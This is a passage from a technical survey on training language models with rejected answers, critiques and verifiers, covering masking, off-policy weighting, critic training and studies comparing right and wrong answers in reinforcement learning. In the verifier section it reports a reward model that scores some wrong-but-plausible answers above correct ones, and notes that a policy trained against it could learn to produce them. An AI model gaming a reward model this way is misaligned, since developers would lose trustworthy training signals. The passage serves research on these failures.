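In sentence-level masking, the developer sets $w_t = 0$ for the nine sound sentences and a negative weight for the sixth. The sound sentences remain as context, but training doesn't penalize them. It does penalize the harmless words that make up most of the false sentence, such as "Opening a window", which could begin a true statement. Edit-level masking avoids this by comparing the revision with a corrected version and putting weights only on the words that changed. If the correction reads "Opening a window does not make the mixture safe", the word "makes" gets a negative weight and "does not make" gets a positive one. The loss on the negatively weighted words still has no lower bound, so their weight needs to shrink as they become less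 likely, as it does in NPO.

Both masks depend on someone locating the error. A written critique may quote the false sentence, but if the critique is mistaken, the mask would select a correct sentence and training would make only that correct text less likely. Masks also don't help with omissions. The refusal to discuss cleaning products contains no false sentence to mark, because its fault is the missing warning.

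### Stored rejections go stale

Developers often collect revisions once and train on them for thousands of steps. During that time the policy changes, and it may stop writing the answers that the filter rejected. If each batch were sampled from the current policy, those answers would rarely appear. Stored rejections instead keep appearing at the same rate, so a plain penalty continues to lower the probability of mistakes that the policy no longer makes, while its new mistakes are missing from the data.

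*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) draws a theoretical link between sampling from the current policy and making bad answers less likely. Both are mode-seeking, meaning they concentrate probability on some good answers instead of spreading it over everything in the training data.

The method in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* allows stored negatives but reduces their weight as they go stale. Accepted answers keep their full weight. A rejected answer's weight is multiplied by

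$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced it. If the policy is now a tenth as likely to write the answer as $\mu$ was, the factor is 0.1. NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would still apply a weight of 0.89 after the same fall. Accepted answers get no such reduction because a good answer that the policy rarely writes is exactly the kind it needs to learn.

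In a test with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, accuracy fell substantially under plain negative updates as the stored data aged. Accuracy stopped improving with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. DPO did better than either, and the tapered method did best.

Revisions are a harder case because they are off-policy from the start. The developer can store the reviser's probability for the text given the critique and use it as $\mu$. Before the ratio is capped at 1, the correction is still right on average, so the developer doesn't need to sum over all possible critiques, which NFT would require. But the ratio is a product over tokens, so if the policy's log-probability per token is only 0.05 lower without the critique, a 200-token revision gets a factor of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. Most long rejected revisions would then have almost no effect, and the method would be close to hard filtering.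 The method is more useful for rejected original responses, which the policy wrote from the prompt alone.

Another approach lowers the average score that centred weights subtract. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) analyses this method, which Arnal and colleagues introduced in 2025 as asymmetric REINFORCE. Each answer's weight becomes $r - \bar r + \delta$, where $\bar r$ is the average score on the prompt and $\delta$ is a positive shift. The update then splits into two parts:

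$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) + \delta \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The second part is ordinary fine-tuning on every stored answer. When the answers are fresh samples from the policy, this part averages to zero, so the shift has no average effect. With stored answers, it keeps the policy close to the distribution they came from. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same interpretation and adds that failures from another policy are not particularly worth learning from.

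In the earlier example of four scored revisions, adding 0.2 to the centred weights changes them from 0.375, 0.175, −0.125 and −0.425 to 0.575, 0.375, 0.075 and −0.225. Training then pushes against the refusal about half as strongly, and the one-line answer, which the filter had wrongly rejected, becomes a weak positive example.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO, the standard method with centred weights, on stale data. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.4% with the shift and 46.4% with GRPO. The shifted method was ahead on four, including MATH500 by 9 points, and behind on the other three, all from mathematics competitions. The size of the shift also matters, because a shift of 0.5 in the bleach example would make all four weights positive, and the model would again learn to imitate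 the refusal.

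## Turning rejections into critique data

Methods that use weights, tags or preference pairs all train a model on the text of the rejected revision. A developer can instead use the rejection to train a model that criticises or judges answers. *Contrastive critique data* consists of better critiques paired with worse ones, or explanations of why one revision passed and another failed. The three forms differ in what the model reads and what it learns to produce.

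| Form | The model reads | The model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained critic | The prompt and the original response | Critiques that lead to accepted revisions |
| Critique fine-tuning | The prompt and a rejected revision | An explanation of why the revision fails |
| Verifier | The prompt and any revision | A score or a verdict |

### Ranking critiques by the revisions they lead to

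Suppose the developer samples two critiques of the answer that recommended mixing bleach and vinegar. One is specific and points out the chlorine gas, asking for a warning and a safer cleaner. The other is vague and objects that the answer discusses dangerous chemicals. The specific critique leads to the full warning, which the filter accepts, and the vague one leads to the refusal, which the filter rejects. The training example consists of the prompt $x$, the original response $y$, the specific critique $c_w$ as chosen and the vague critique $c_l$ as rejected. The developer can then train the critic $\kappa_\theta$, the model that writes critiques, using the DPO loss with the two critiques in place of the two answers.

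The refusal doesn't appear in this loss because it was used only to decide which critique was better. The loss makes the vague critique less likely, so likelihood displacement can still occur, but in the critic's text.

Reinforcement learning can use the same outcomes without building pairs. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic of computer programs from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A fixed copy of the same model wrote a program for each of 18,820 competition problems, the critic wrote several critiques of it, and the fixed copy wrote one revision per critique. A critique's reward $R_i$ was 1 if its revision passed all the problem's tests and 0 otherwise. Its weight in training was

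$$w_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that program. If one of four critiques succeeds, it gets a weight of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, training learns nothing from them.

Before this stage, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the critic on critiques the model wrote when it could see the test results. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, as percentages of all problems.

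| Critic | Solved | Wrong program made right | Right program made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Then trained on outcomes | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

Only 7.88% of the programs were initially correct, so the fine-tuned critic led the programming model to break 38% of its correct programs. Training on outcomes cut this to 11%. The improvement was smaller on two easier benchmarks, at 2.7 and 1.0 points. The revised programs also timed out more often, on 16.6% of the problems in one benchmark compared with 10.5% for the first attempts.

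### When a good critique is followed by a bad revision

In that experiment, a critique's reward depended on a single revision, and a good critique can be followed by a bad revision. Suppose critique A leads to an accepted revision 75% of the time and critique B 25% of the time. With one revision each, A ranks higher if its revision is accepted and B's is rejected, which happens 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). B ranks higher 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), and they tie the other 38%. Sampling more revisions per critique and comparing how many are accepted makes the ranking more reliable.

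| Revisions per critique | Ranked correctly | Ranked wrongly | Tied | Revisions to write and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 6% | 38% | 2 |
| 3 | 83% | 4% | 13% | 6 |
| 5 | 92% | 2% | 6% | 10 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.4% | 1% | 20 |

Critiques of similar quality need many more revisions to be ranked reliably. If two critiques lead to revisions with acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, a ranking based on five revisions per critique is wrong 17% of the time and tied 20% of the time.

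With a fixed number of revisions, it can be better to test more pairs of critiques than to test one pair repeatedly. Ten revisions can test each critique in one pair five times, which gives an average of 0.92 correct rankings and 0.02 wrong ones, or each critique in five pairs once, which gives 2.8 correct rankings and 0.3 wrong ones. The second option produces three times as many correct rankings, although 10% of its untied rankings are wrong instead of 2%. Training over thousands of critiques averages out much of this noise, so Xie and colleagues could use just one revision per critique. The noise still made PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how good each critique is, unstable in their tests.

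Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, sampled four critiques of each original response and five revisions for each critique. A judge model compared every revision with the original twice, once in each order, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first or second. That makes 40 comparisons per original, or 320,000 for the 8,000 originals that each critic trained on. A critique's utility $u(c)$ is the average of its ten comparisons, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The loss for a critique is

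$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log \frac{\kappa_\theta(c \mid x, y)}{\kappa_0(c \mid x, y)} + \log Z - \frac{u(c)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the critic before training. The target is the same exponential one as in reward-weighted regression. With $\beta = 0.5$ and two critiques whose utilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the loss is lowest when the first is 1.46 times as likely as before and the second 0.54 times as likely. The weaker critique therefore has a definite target, whereas a plain negative weight would keep pushing it down.

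Yu and colleagues compared this critic with one trained by DPO on a judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. For critics based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the revision to the original response (counting ties as half) and the revisions' accuracy on GSM8K, where the original responses scored 42.1%.

| Critic | Revision preferred (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
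| Untrained | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| Trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| Trained on revision outcomes | 84.3 | 71.0 |

The critiques that human raters preferred did not always lead to better revisions. On question answering, raters preferred the critiques from the critic trained on preferred critiques by 40.0% to 32.5%, but they preferred the revisions from the outcome-trained critic by 47.5% to 37.5%. These figures come from only 40 responses. Sampling fewer critiques and revisions made the outcome-trained critic slightly worse, but even with two critiques and one revision per critique, it beat the critic trained on preferred critiques.

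More revisions show how often success follows a critique, but the reviser might have succeeded without it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tested this by having Qwen3-8B revise the same pieces of writing with different feedback. Before revision, the pieces averaged 72.33 on a writing benchmark.

| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a second attempt | +0.97 |
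| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different response | +0.55 |
| Critique of this response | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement came from trying again. Comparing critiques of the same original removes most of this effect, because a second attempt helps them all. The paper's joint scoring of critique and revision reduces the noise that remains. Its judge checks whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that aspect improved. A critic trained on these scores produced the 2.78-point improvement, compared with 2.11 points for a critic trained on outcomes alone. When the researchers then trained the policy on the resulting revisions, the difference shrank to 0.33 points.

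Outcome rewards can also leave the critic poor at telling good originals from bad ones. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that critics rewarded for correct revisions became too cautious and left errors in place. Adding a reward for fixing wrong answers made them encourage changes to correct ones. Xi and colleagues therefore first rewarded the critic for judging whether the original was correct, and kept that reward when they added one for revision outcomes. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with one trained by Xie and colleagues' method and 58.4% with one trained by *Critique-RL*. The accuracy of the critic's verdicts rose from 71.4% to 85.2%. *RefCritic* reports that rewarding successful revisions improved the critic's judgement too, so the weakness may depend on the starting model. *ReCrit*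 (2026) addresses this weakness by scoring corrected errors and abandoned right answers separately, since a reward for the final answer alone cannot distinguish an abandoned right answer from one that was wrong all along.

### Explaining why a revision failed

In critique fine-tuning, the rejected revision $y'$ is part of the input, and the target is a critique of it. For the refusal to discuss cleaning products, the target might read, "This avoids the dangerous advice but never mentions the chlorine gas, so the user may still mix the two." The loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the critique:

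$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x, y', c_{<t})$$

The loss sums over only the critique's tokens, so the refusal's tokens have a weight of 0. The refusal serves as context, as failed attempts did in RISE, and the loss doesn't train the model to imitate or avoid it. Any effect on the model's answers must come from generalisation, which is possible because criticising and answering use the same parameters.

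An, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*. They collected wrong solutions from several models and had GPT-4 find the faulty step, explain it and correct it. Adding these corrections to ordinary worked solutions improved the fine-tuned models. The training target includes a correct solution, so the model learns to imitate that solution as well as to find mistakes.

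Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, isolated the effect of training on critiques. They took 50,000 questions with answers of mixed quality, mostly in mathematics and science, and had GPT-4o write a critique and a verdict for each answer. They compared this data with other training sets of the same size. At test time, every model answered directly, without writing a critique. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

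| Training target | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 |
| The original answers | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques, shorter examples only | 55.2 |
| Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini | 52.0 |

Training on critiques scores 16.7 points higher than hard filtering, which trains only on the answers that GPT-4o judged correct. Much of that difference comes from GPT-4o's knowledge, which only the critiques contain. Training on GPT-4o's own answers is the fairer comparison, and critiques beat it by 6.7 points. With two other base models, critiques beat the best imitation data by 3.5 and 10.4 points.

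This is strong evidence that critiques can be good training data, but weaker evidence for using rejected revisions. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so many of the critiques confirmed a good answer, and no run used only the failures. The critiques also came from a stronger model, which a developer whose model criticises its own revisions would not have. Mixing in 50,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered the average to 54.8%, so critique data may not combine well with hard filtering.

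*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) adapts the format to agents, which act in several steps. When an expert flags an action as a mistake, the action stays in the conversation, and the model receives a fixed message about the flag. The model is trained to explain the mistake and then produce the correct action. The developer uses these messages only in training.

### Training a verifier for later use

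A verifier learns from accepted and rejected revisions alike. In the simplest format, each example has a prompt, a revision and the filter's decision $A$ (1 or 0, as in hard filtering). If $s$ is the verifier's estimate of the probability that the revision is good, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -A \log s - (1-A)\log(1-s)$$

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. In each of three rounds, a model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. The correct ones trained the next version of that model, as in hard filtering, and all 16 went into the verifier's data. The verifier was a second language model, trained by DPO to prefer the correct solution in each pair. It scored each solution by the probability it assigned to the text. At test time, the first model wrote 64 solutions and the verifier picked one. With Llama 2 models,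 this improved accuracy over earlier self-improvement and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 points in programming.

Some of the improvement over methods without a verifier comes from having 64 attempts. But the verifier also picked better answers than a majority vote over the same number of attempts, so it had learned something from the labels.

The same training soon made the verifier worse at writing solutions, but within 2,000 updates it became much better at choosing between them. Because the verifier isn't used to write, a fall in the probability of good text matters little as long as good solutions still rank above bad ones. Keeping the verifier separate therefore avoids much of the damage that negative examples can do to a policy. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to select training data for the next round, but found no substantial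 benefit on the one programming benchmark they tested.

A verifier can also reason in writing before it gives a verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains such a verifier to judge the work of coding agents. Less than 9% of the training data includes written reasoning to imitate. The rest has only test results and is used for reinforcement learning, which rewards the verifier for a correct verdict.

High accuracy on ordinary rejected answers does not make a verifier safe to train against. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a reward model $r$ on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the loss

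$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l)) + \lambda\,(r(y_w) + r(y_l))^2$$

The first term depends only on the difference between the scores, and the second keeps the scores centred on 0. The reward model ordered 98.9% of 14,181 pairs correctly. Di and colleagues then used it to train another model to write wrong answers that looked right. In one example, a wrong answer scored 3.34 and the correct one 3.21. They wanted such answers as difficult negative examples for DPO, but a policy trained to score well with this reward model could produce such answers too.

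### When the filter wrongly rejects a revision

The filter's mistakes can also introduce errors into critique data. Critique fine-tuning doesn't make the wrongly rejected one-line answer less likely, as a negative weight would, but it trains the model to explain what is wrong with a correct answer. A critique writer told only that the filter rejected the answer may invent a fault. In the earlier example of 1,000 revisions, 90 of the 370 rejected ones were good, so about a quarter of the explanations would describe faults that don't exist.

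Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some errors do little harm. They read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, yet training on the critiques still beat training on GPT-4o's answers. Preference training seems more sensitive to errors. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) found that DPO's win rate fell markedly as the share of reversed pairs rose to 40%. But nobody has compared the two methods on the same data with the same errors. Wang and colleagues also had no set of error-free critiques for comparison, so we don't know how much the inaccurate ones hurt. GPT-4o also judged each answer itself, so its critiques were never written to justify a filter's mistake.

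Outcome-trained critics have some protection against random errors. Suppose critique A leads to a good revision 75% of the time and critique B 25% of the time, and the filter accepts 85% of good revisions and 30% of bad ones, as before. The acceptance rates are then 71% and 44%. With one revision each, the ranking is correct 40% of the time, wrong 13% of the time, and otherwise tied. With five each, it is correct 73% of the time and wrong 11% of the time, so the added correct rankings come mostly from former ties. Yu and colleagues found that the choice of judge mattered little, since all but the least accurate one produced critics whose revisions won 82% to 84% of comparisons. However, sampling more revisions does not protect against a consistent bias. If the filter always rejects short answers, critiques that recommend shortening the answer will lose every time.

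Invented faults do harm when the critic is judging a good answer. In one example, Wang and colleagues asked their trained model how many ways there are to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses. It correctly answered 16, then criticised the solution for an assumption the solution had not made and marked it incorrect. When they had the model criticise and redo its own work at test time, its accuracy on MATH fell by about one or two points at the same sampling setting.

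*LEDGE* (2026) measured the damage in a system that checks generated images and edits the ones it considers faulty. Its baseline critic chose to edit 65 of 888 correct images, and 23 of those edits made the image wrong. A different critic edited 22.0% of the correct images before training and 6.5% after training on correct labels. If 35% of its needless edits did damage, as with the baseline, it would spoil 77 of every 1,000 good answers before training and 23 after. A filter that accepts 30% of bad revisions would then let 23 of the untrained critic's bad revisions, or 7 of the trained critic's, into the next round's training data as good examples. False rejections can therefore add bad revisions to later training data, even though the first round never trained against a good answer.

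A developer can at least check written critiques. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, a judge with the reference answer labels each fault in a critique as real or "not an error". Without a reference answer, a developer can have the critique writer judge the revision before it sees the filter's verdict, and drop the example if the two disagree. This would lose some correctly rejected revisions, but it would also remove wrongly rejected ones that the critique writer recognises as good. *ProCrit* (2026) tests the critic's feedback on a fixed reviser and gives no credit if the revision is no better, which discourages unnecessary criticism. Training the critic on accepted revisions too, with "nothing to correct" as the target, can teach it that some answers need no changes.

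## What rejected answers add when the labels are right

The case for training on rejected answers rests on four premises:

- The rejected answers are mistakes that the model in training is likely to make.
- Training on accepted answers alone leaves those mistakes fairly likely.
- The filter is right that they are mistakes.
- The loss turns that verdict into a useful change in the model.

If the filter is often wrong, researchers can't tell whether the other premises hold, so they mostly test those premises on questions with an answer key, nearly all of them mathematics problems. A program compares each final answer with the key and is rarely wrong, but it doesn't check the steps that led to the answer.

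### Good answers do not crowd out plausible bad ones

When training makes the right answer more likely, other answers must become less likely, but not necessarily the most tempting wrong one. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 6,615 school science questions with their right answers. The right answers became more likely, but the most likely wrong option lost little probability. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 60% to 66%.

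They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the same questions, each with a wrong option as its answer. To choose an answer in the test, they subtracted each option's log-probability under the second copy from its log-probability under the first. Accuracy rose to 81%. Most of this gain came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, a step that added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one. That few wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that pretraining had already supplied the knowledge and that plausible wrong answers had obscured it.

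This is good evidence that wrong answers carry information that right answers lack. It is weaker evidence for DPO or negative weights, because both copies learned by imitation and the subtraction came afterwards, so training never pushed directly against a wrong answer. The pair of models also can't easily write answers, so the method only works for scoring answers from another source.

### Pairs that locate the mistake

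*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) measured how much training data right and wrong solutions are worth. The models it used are now old, but the experiment clearly shows that the value of a wrong solution depends heavily on how a developer uses it.

GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions. The researchers fine-tuned much weaker 7-billion-parameter models on growing amounts of this data. The error rate fell roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $N^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $N$ is the number of problems, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

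They then applied hard filtering, sampling 100 solutions to each problem from the fine-tuned model and keeping up to four different correct ones. Training on these worked as well as training on twice as many problems with the stronger models' solutions. Some of the benefit came from having several solutions per problem, but training on one self-written solution per problem still beat training on one from the stronger models by more than a percentage point. The fine-tuned model's solutions are easier to learn without memorising because the pretrained model already gave them a higher likelihood than the stronger models' solutions.

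Training on more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to spurious steps. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet, has half the price, and gets $45 from her family, so she needs $5 more. A sampled solution includes a step stating that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, then ignores that number and reaches the right answer. The filter accepts the solution because its final answer matches the answer key, despite the bad step. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write similar steps, which can lead to wrong answers on other problems. When the researchers deliberately inserted spurious steps into accepted solutions and trained on them, the resulting model did worse than the model that had generated the solutions.

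Wrong solutions could in principle expose these steps, but ordinary DPO, which paired each correct solution with an arbitrary wrong one, gave no improvement over the fine-tuned model, and results got worse as the number of problems grew. This is the credit problem again, since training on such a pair also rewards the spurious steps in the correct solution and penalizes the sound ones in the wrong solution.

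*Per-step DPO*, a method from Hwang and colleagues that Setlur and colleagues adapted, looks for the step that did the damage:

1. Sample a wrong solution and split it into steps.
2. After each step, have a model complete the solution several times, and estimate the chance of reaching the right answer.
3. Find the first step at which this chance is lowest, called the first pit.
4. Cut off the solution after that step and use the shortened text as the rejected answer, with a correct solution as the chosen one.

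Setlur and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of five completions succeeds. If a single completion succeeds with probability $p$, this value is $Q = 1-(1-p)^5$. The advantage of step $i$ is the change it causes, $A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$. An invented solution with four steps might look like this:

| Step | One completion succeeds | One of five succeeds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 | – |
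| 2 | 0.50 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | −0.74 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0 |

Step 3 is the pit. Step 4 merely continues a solution that has already failed, so the method leaves it out. Steps 1 and 2 are sound but still sit in the rejected text. In the idealised version of the method, both answers in a pair share the steps before the pit, so those steps cancel. For that version Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optimum as maximising

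$$\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

over solutions from the fine-tuned model, where $y_i$ is now a whole step. These are the exponential weights of advantage-weighted regression, applied to steps instead of answers. A good step in a failed solution can therefore keep a high weight.

Per-step DPO did as well as fine-tuning on about eight times as many problems. By the fitted rates, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, so the gain is real but smaller than the multiple suggests. The multiple also leaves out computing. With eight wrong solutions per problem, four steps in each and five completions per step, the search needs 160 completions per problem.

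The same search explains how a model unlearns spurious steps. The model has usually copied such a step imperfectly, so completions that follow it often fail, and the step gets a low value and ends up in a rejected text. Per-step DPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on inserted spurious steps by more than six points. The most useful negatives here came from correct solutions, which the filter had accepted. Searching those solutions for low-value steps as well, and rejecting the text up to each such step, reduced errors on MATH further at every dataset size.

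This only works if the estimated values are sound. A model that has memorised its training problems will still reach the right answer to those problems after a spurious step, so the step gets a high value and training reinforces it. On a small path-finding task, per-step DPO helped when it started from early checkpoints but not when it started from one that had been trained too long.

### Training on right answers only or wrong answers only

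Setlur and colleagues collected their solutions once, but in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new attempts, so the wrong answers are always its current mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used this setting to study the effects of right and wrong answers separately. For each of 7,500 MATH problems, the model wrote eight attempts at a time. One run trained only on the right attempts, with a weight of 1, and another only on the wrong ones, with a weight of −1.

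They scored the models by pass@$k$, the share of problems with at least one right answer among $k$ attempts. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A problem the model solves once in 50 attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1 but will nearly always count as solved within 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable the model is, and pass@256 measures how many problems it can solve at all. The table gives both, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

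| Trained on | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

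With one attempt per problem, training on right answers and training on wrong answers give similar results. With 256 attempts, the model trained on right answers can no longer solve some problems that it could solve before training, while the model trained on wrong answers can still solve all the problems it could before. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the differences there amount to a few problems, but MATH has far more and shows the same pattern.

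Zhu and colleagues trace this to diversity, which they measure by the entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when the split is 99 to 1. It fell fast when the model trained only on right answers, stayed close to its starting level when it trained only on wrong ones, and was in between when it trained on both. Each update on a right answer takes probability from everything else, including other ways to solve the problem. Training on wrong answers stops updating the model on a problem once every attempt succeeds.

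The researchers also trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, with its mode for reasoning at length before answering switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0% with one attempt, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode switched on. GRPO reached 93.9%, and training on right answers gave no improvement. These results fit the explanation that training on wrong answers helps by removing what keeps the model from using an ability it already has.

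Training on wrong answers alone is unstable, however. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps, but not when right answers kept a tenth of their weight. Both models also come from the Qwen family, which is unusually strong at mathematics before this training.

### How close accepted answers come on their own

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found much less benefit from training on wrong answers. Their baseline, RAFT, repeats hard filtering on fresh samples. An improved version, RAFT++, corrects for changes in the policy since it generated each batch, and clips the correction to limit the influence of any single example. Neither trains on wrong answers. The table shows accuracy in percent over three mathematics benchmarks, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

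| Method | Wrong answers used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| DPO, repeated on new samples | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce (weights of 1 and −1) | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. It beat plain RAFT by 4.0 points on Qwen, but most of that gain came from better handling of right answers, so a comparison with plain RAFT alone would have overstated the benefit of training on wrong ones. On Llama, the crude version of negative training did worse than using no negatives.

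To find out why GRPO outperforms Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues changed Reinforce one piece at a time on the Llama model. The largest gain came from dropping every prompt on which all the attempts were wrong. On these prompts, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four answers and has no correct answer to make more likely. GRPO's centred weights are zero there, and hard filtering skips these prompts too. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO owes its advantage mainly to skipping them.

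However, one of their variants also gives a weight of zero when every attempt is wrong, because it subtracts the average score on each prompt. This change alone did not improve the reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point. Skipping such prompts probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies mostly agree where they measure the same thing. Xiong and colleagues report accuracy per attempt, which corresponds to pass@1. Zhu and colleagues' model trained on right answers was 2.2 points behind GRPO on MATH at pass@1, and slightly ahead of it on the other two benchmarks. The large differences appear only with many attempts, which Xiong and colleagues did not test. They found that entropy collapsed under RAFT++, much as it did in Zhu and colleagues' study. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds,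 then slowed, and GRPO overtook it.

The studies also differ in how often the model failed completely. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B found at least one right answer in eight attempts on 88% of MATH test problems, so it would have given only wrong answers on about 12%. Llama-3.2-3B started at 13% accuracy and had four attempts per problem. If its training problems were as hard as the benchmarks, it would have given only wrong answers on at least 57% of them. Training against wrong answers is much safer when the model often finds the right one.

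Two newer comparisons support this. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on three models, and training on both right and wrong answers worked best on all of them. Training on wrong answers alone did about as well as training on both at 32 attempts only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from the original study. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on wrong answers alone eventually led to garbled text, while training on right answers alone taught the model to guess without working through the problem. On the third model, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, training on either kind of answer alone made reasoning worse.

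Tang and colleagues also varied the weights of right and wrong answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio of the weights mattered much more than their size, and giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best. On all three models, the earlier recipe, which gives right answers a tenth of the weight, beat DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, by about one point on average. Weighting selected tokens instead of whole answers beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points. This method gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in right answers and high-confidence tokens in wrong ones, then gradually removes it, because keeping it for too long made training collapse.

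Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 1,800 GSM8K problems. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, they call negative feedback indispensable, but their results support that only for the smallest model. The table shows the models' average accuracy in percent on five English mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the negative weights | RAFT |
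|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 35.7 | 36.0 |

Without negatives, the 0.5B model collapsed within 20 steps into very short, useless answers and finished below its starting score of 19.8%. The two larger models lost between 0.3 and 1.6 points. The collapse may be partly due to the scoring, which gave 0.1 points for correct formatting. The version of RAFT used here trains on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so when every answer was wrong, the model could have been trained on a wrong answer that was correctly formatted. A filter that accepted only right answers would have skipped that prompt.

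### Which wrong answers are worth keeping

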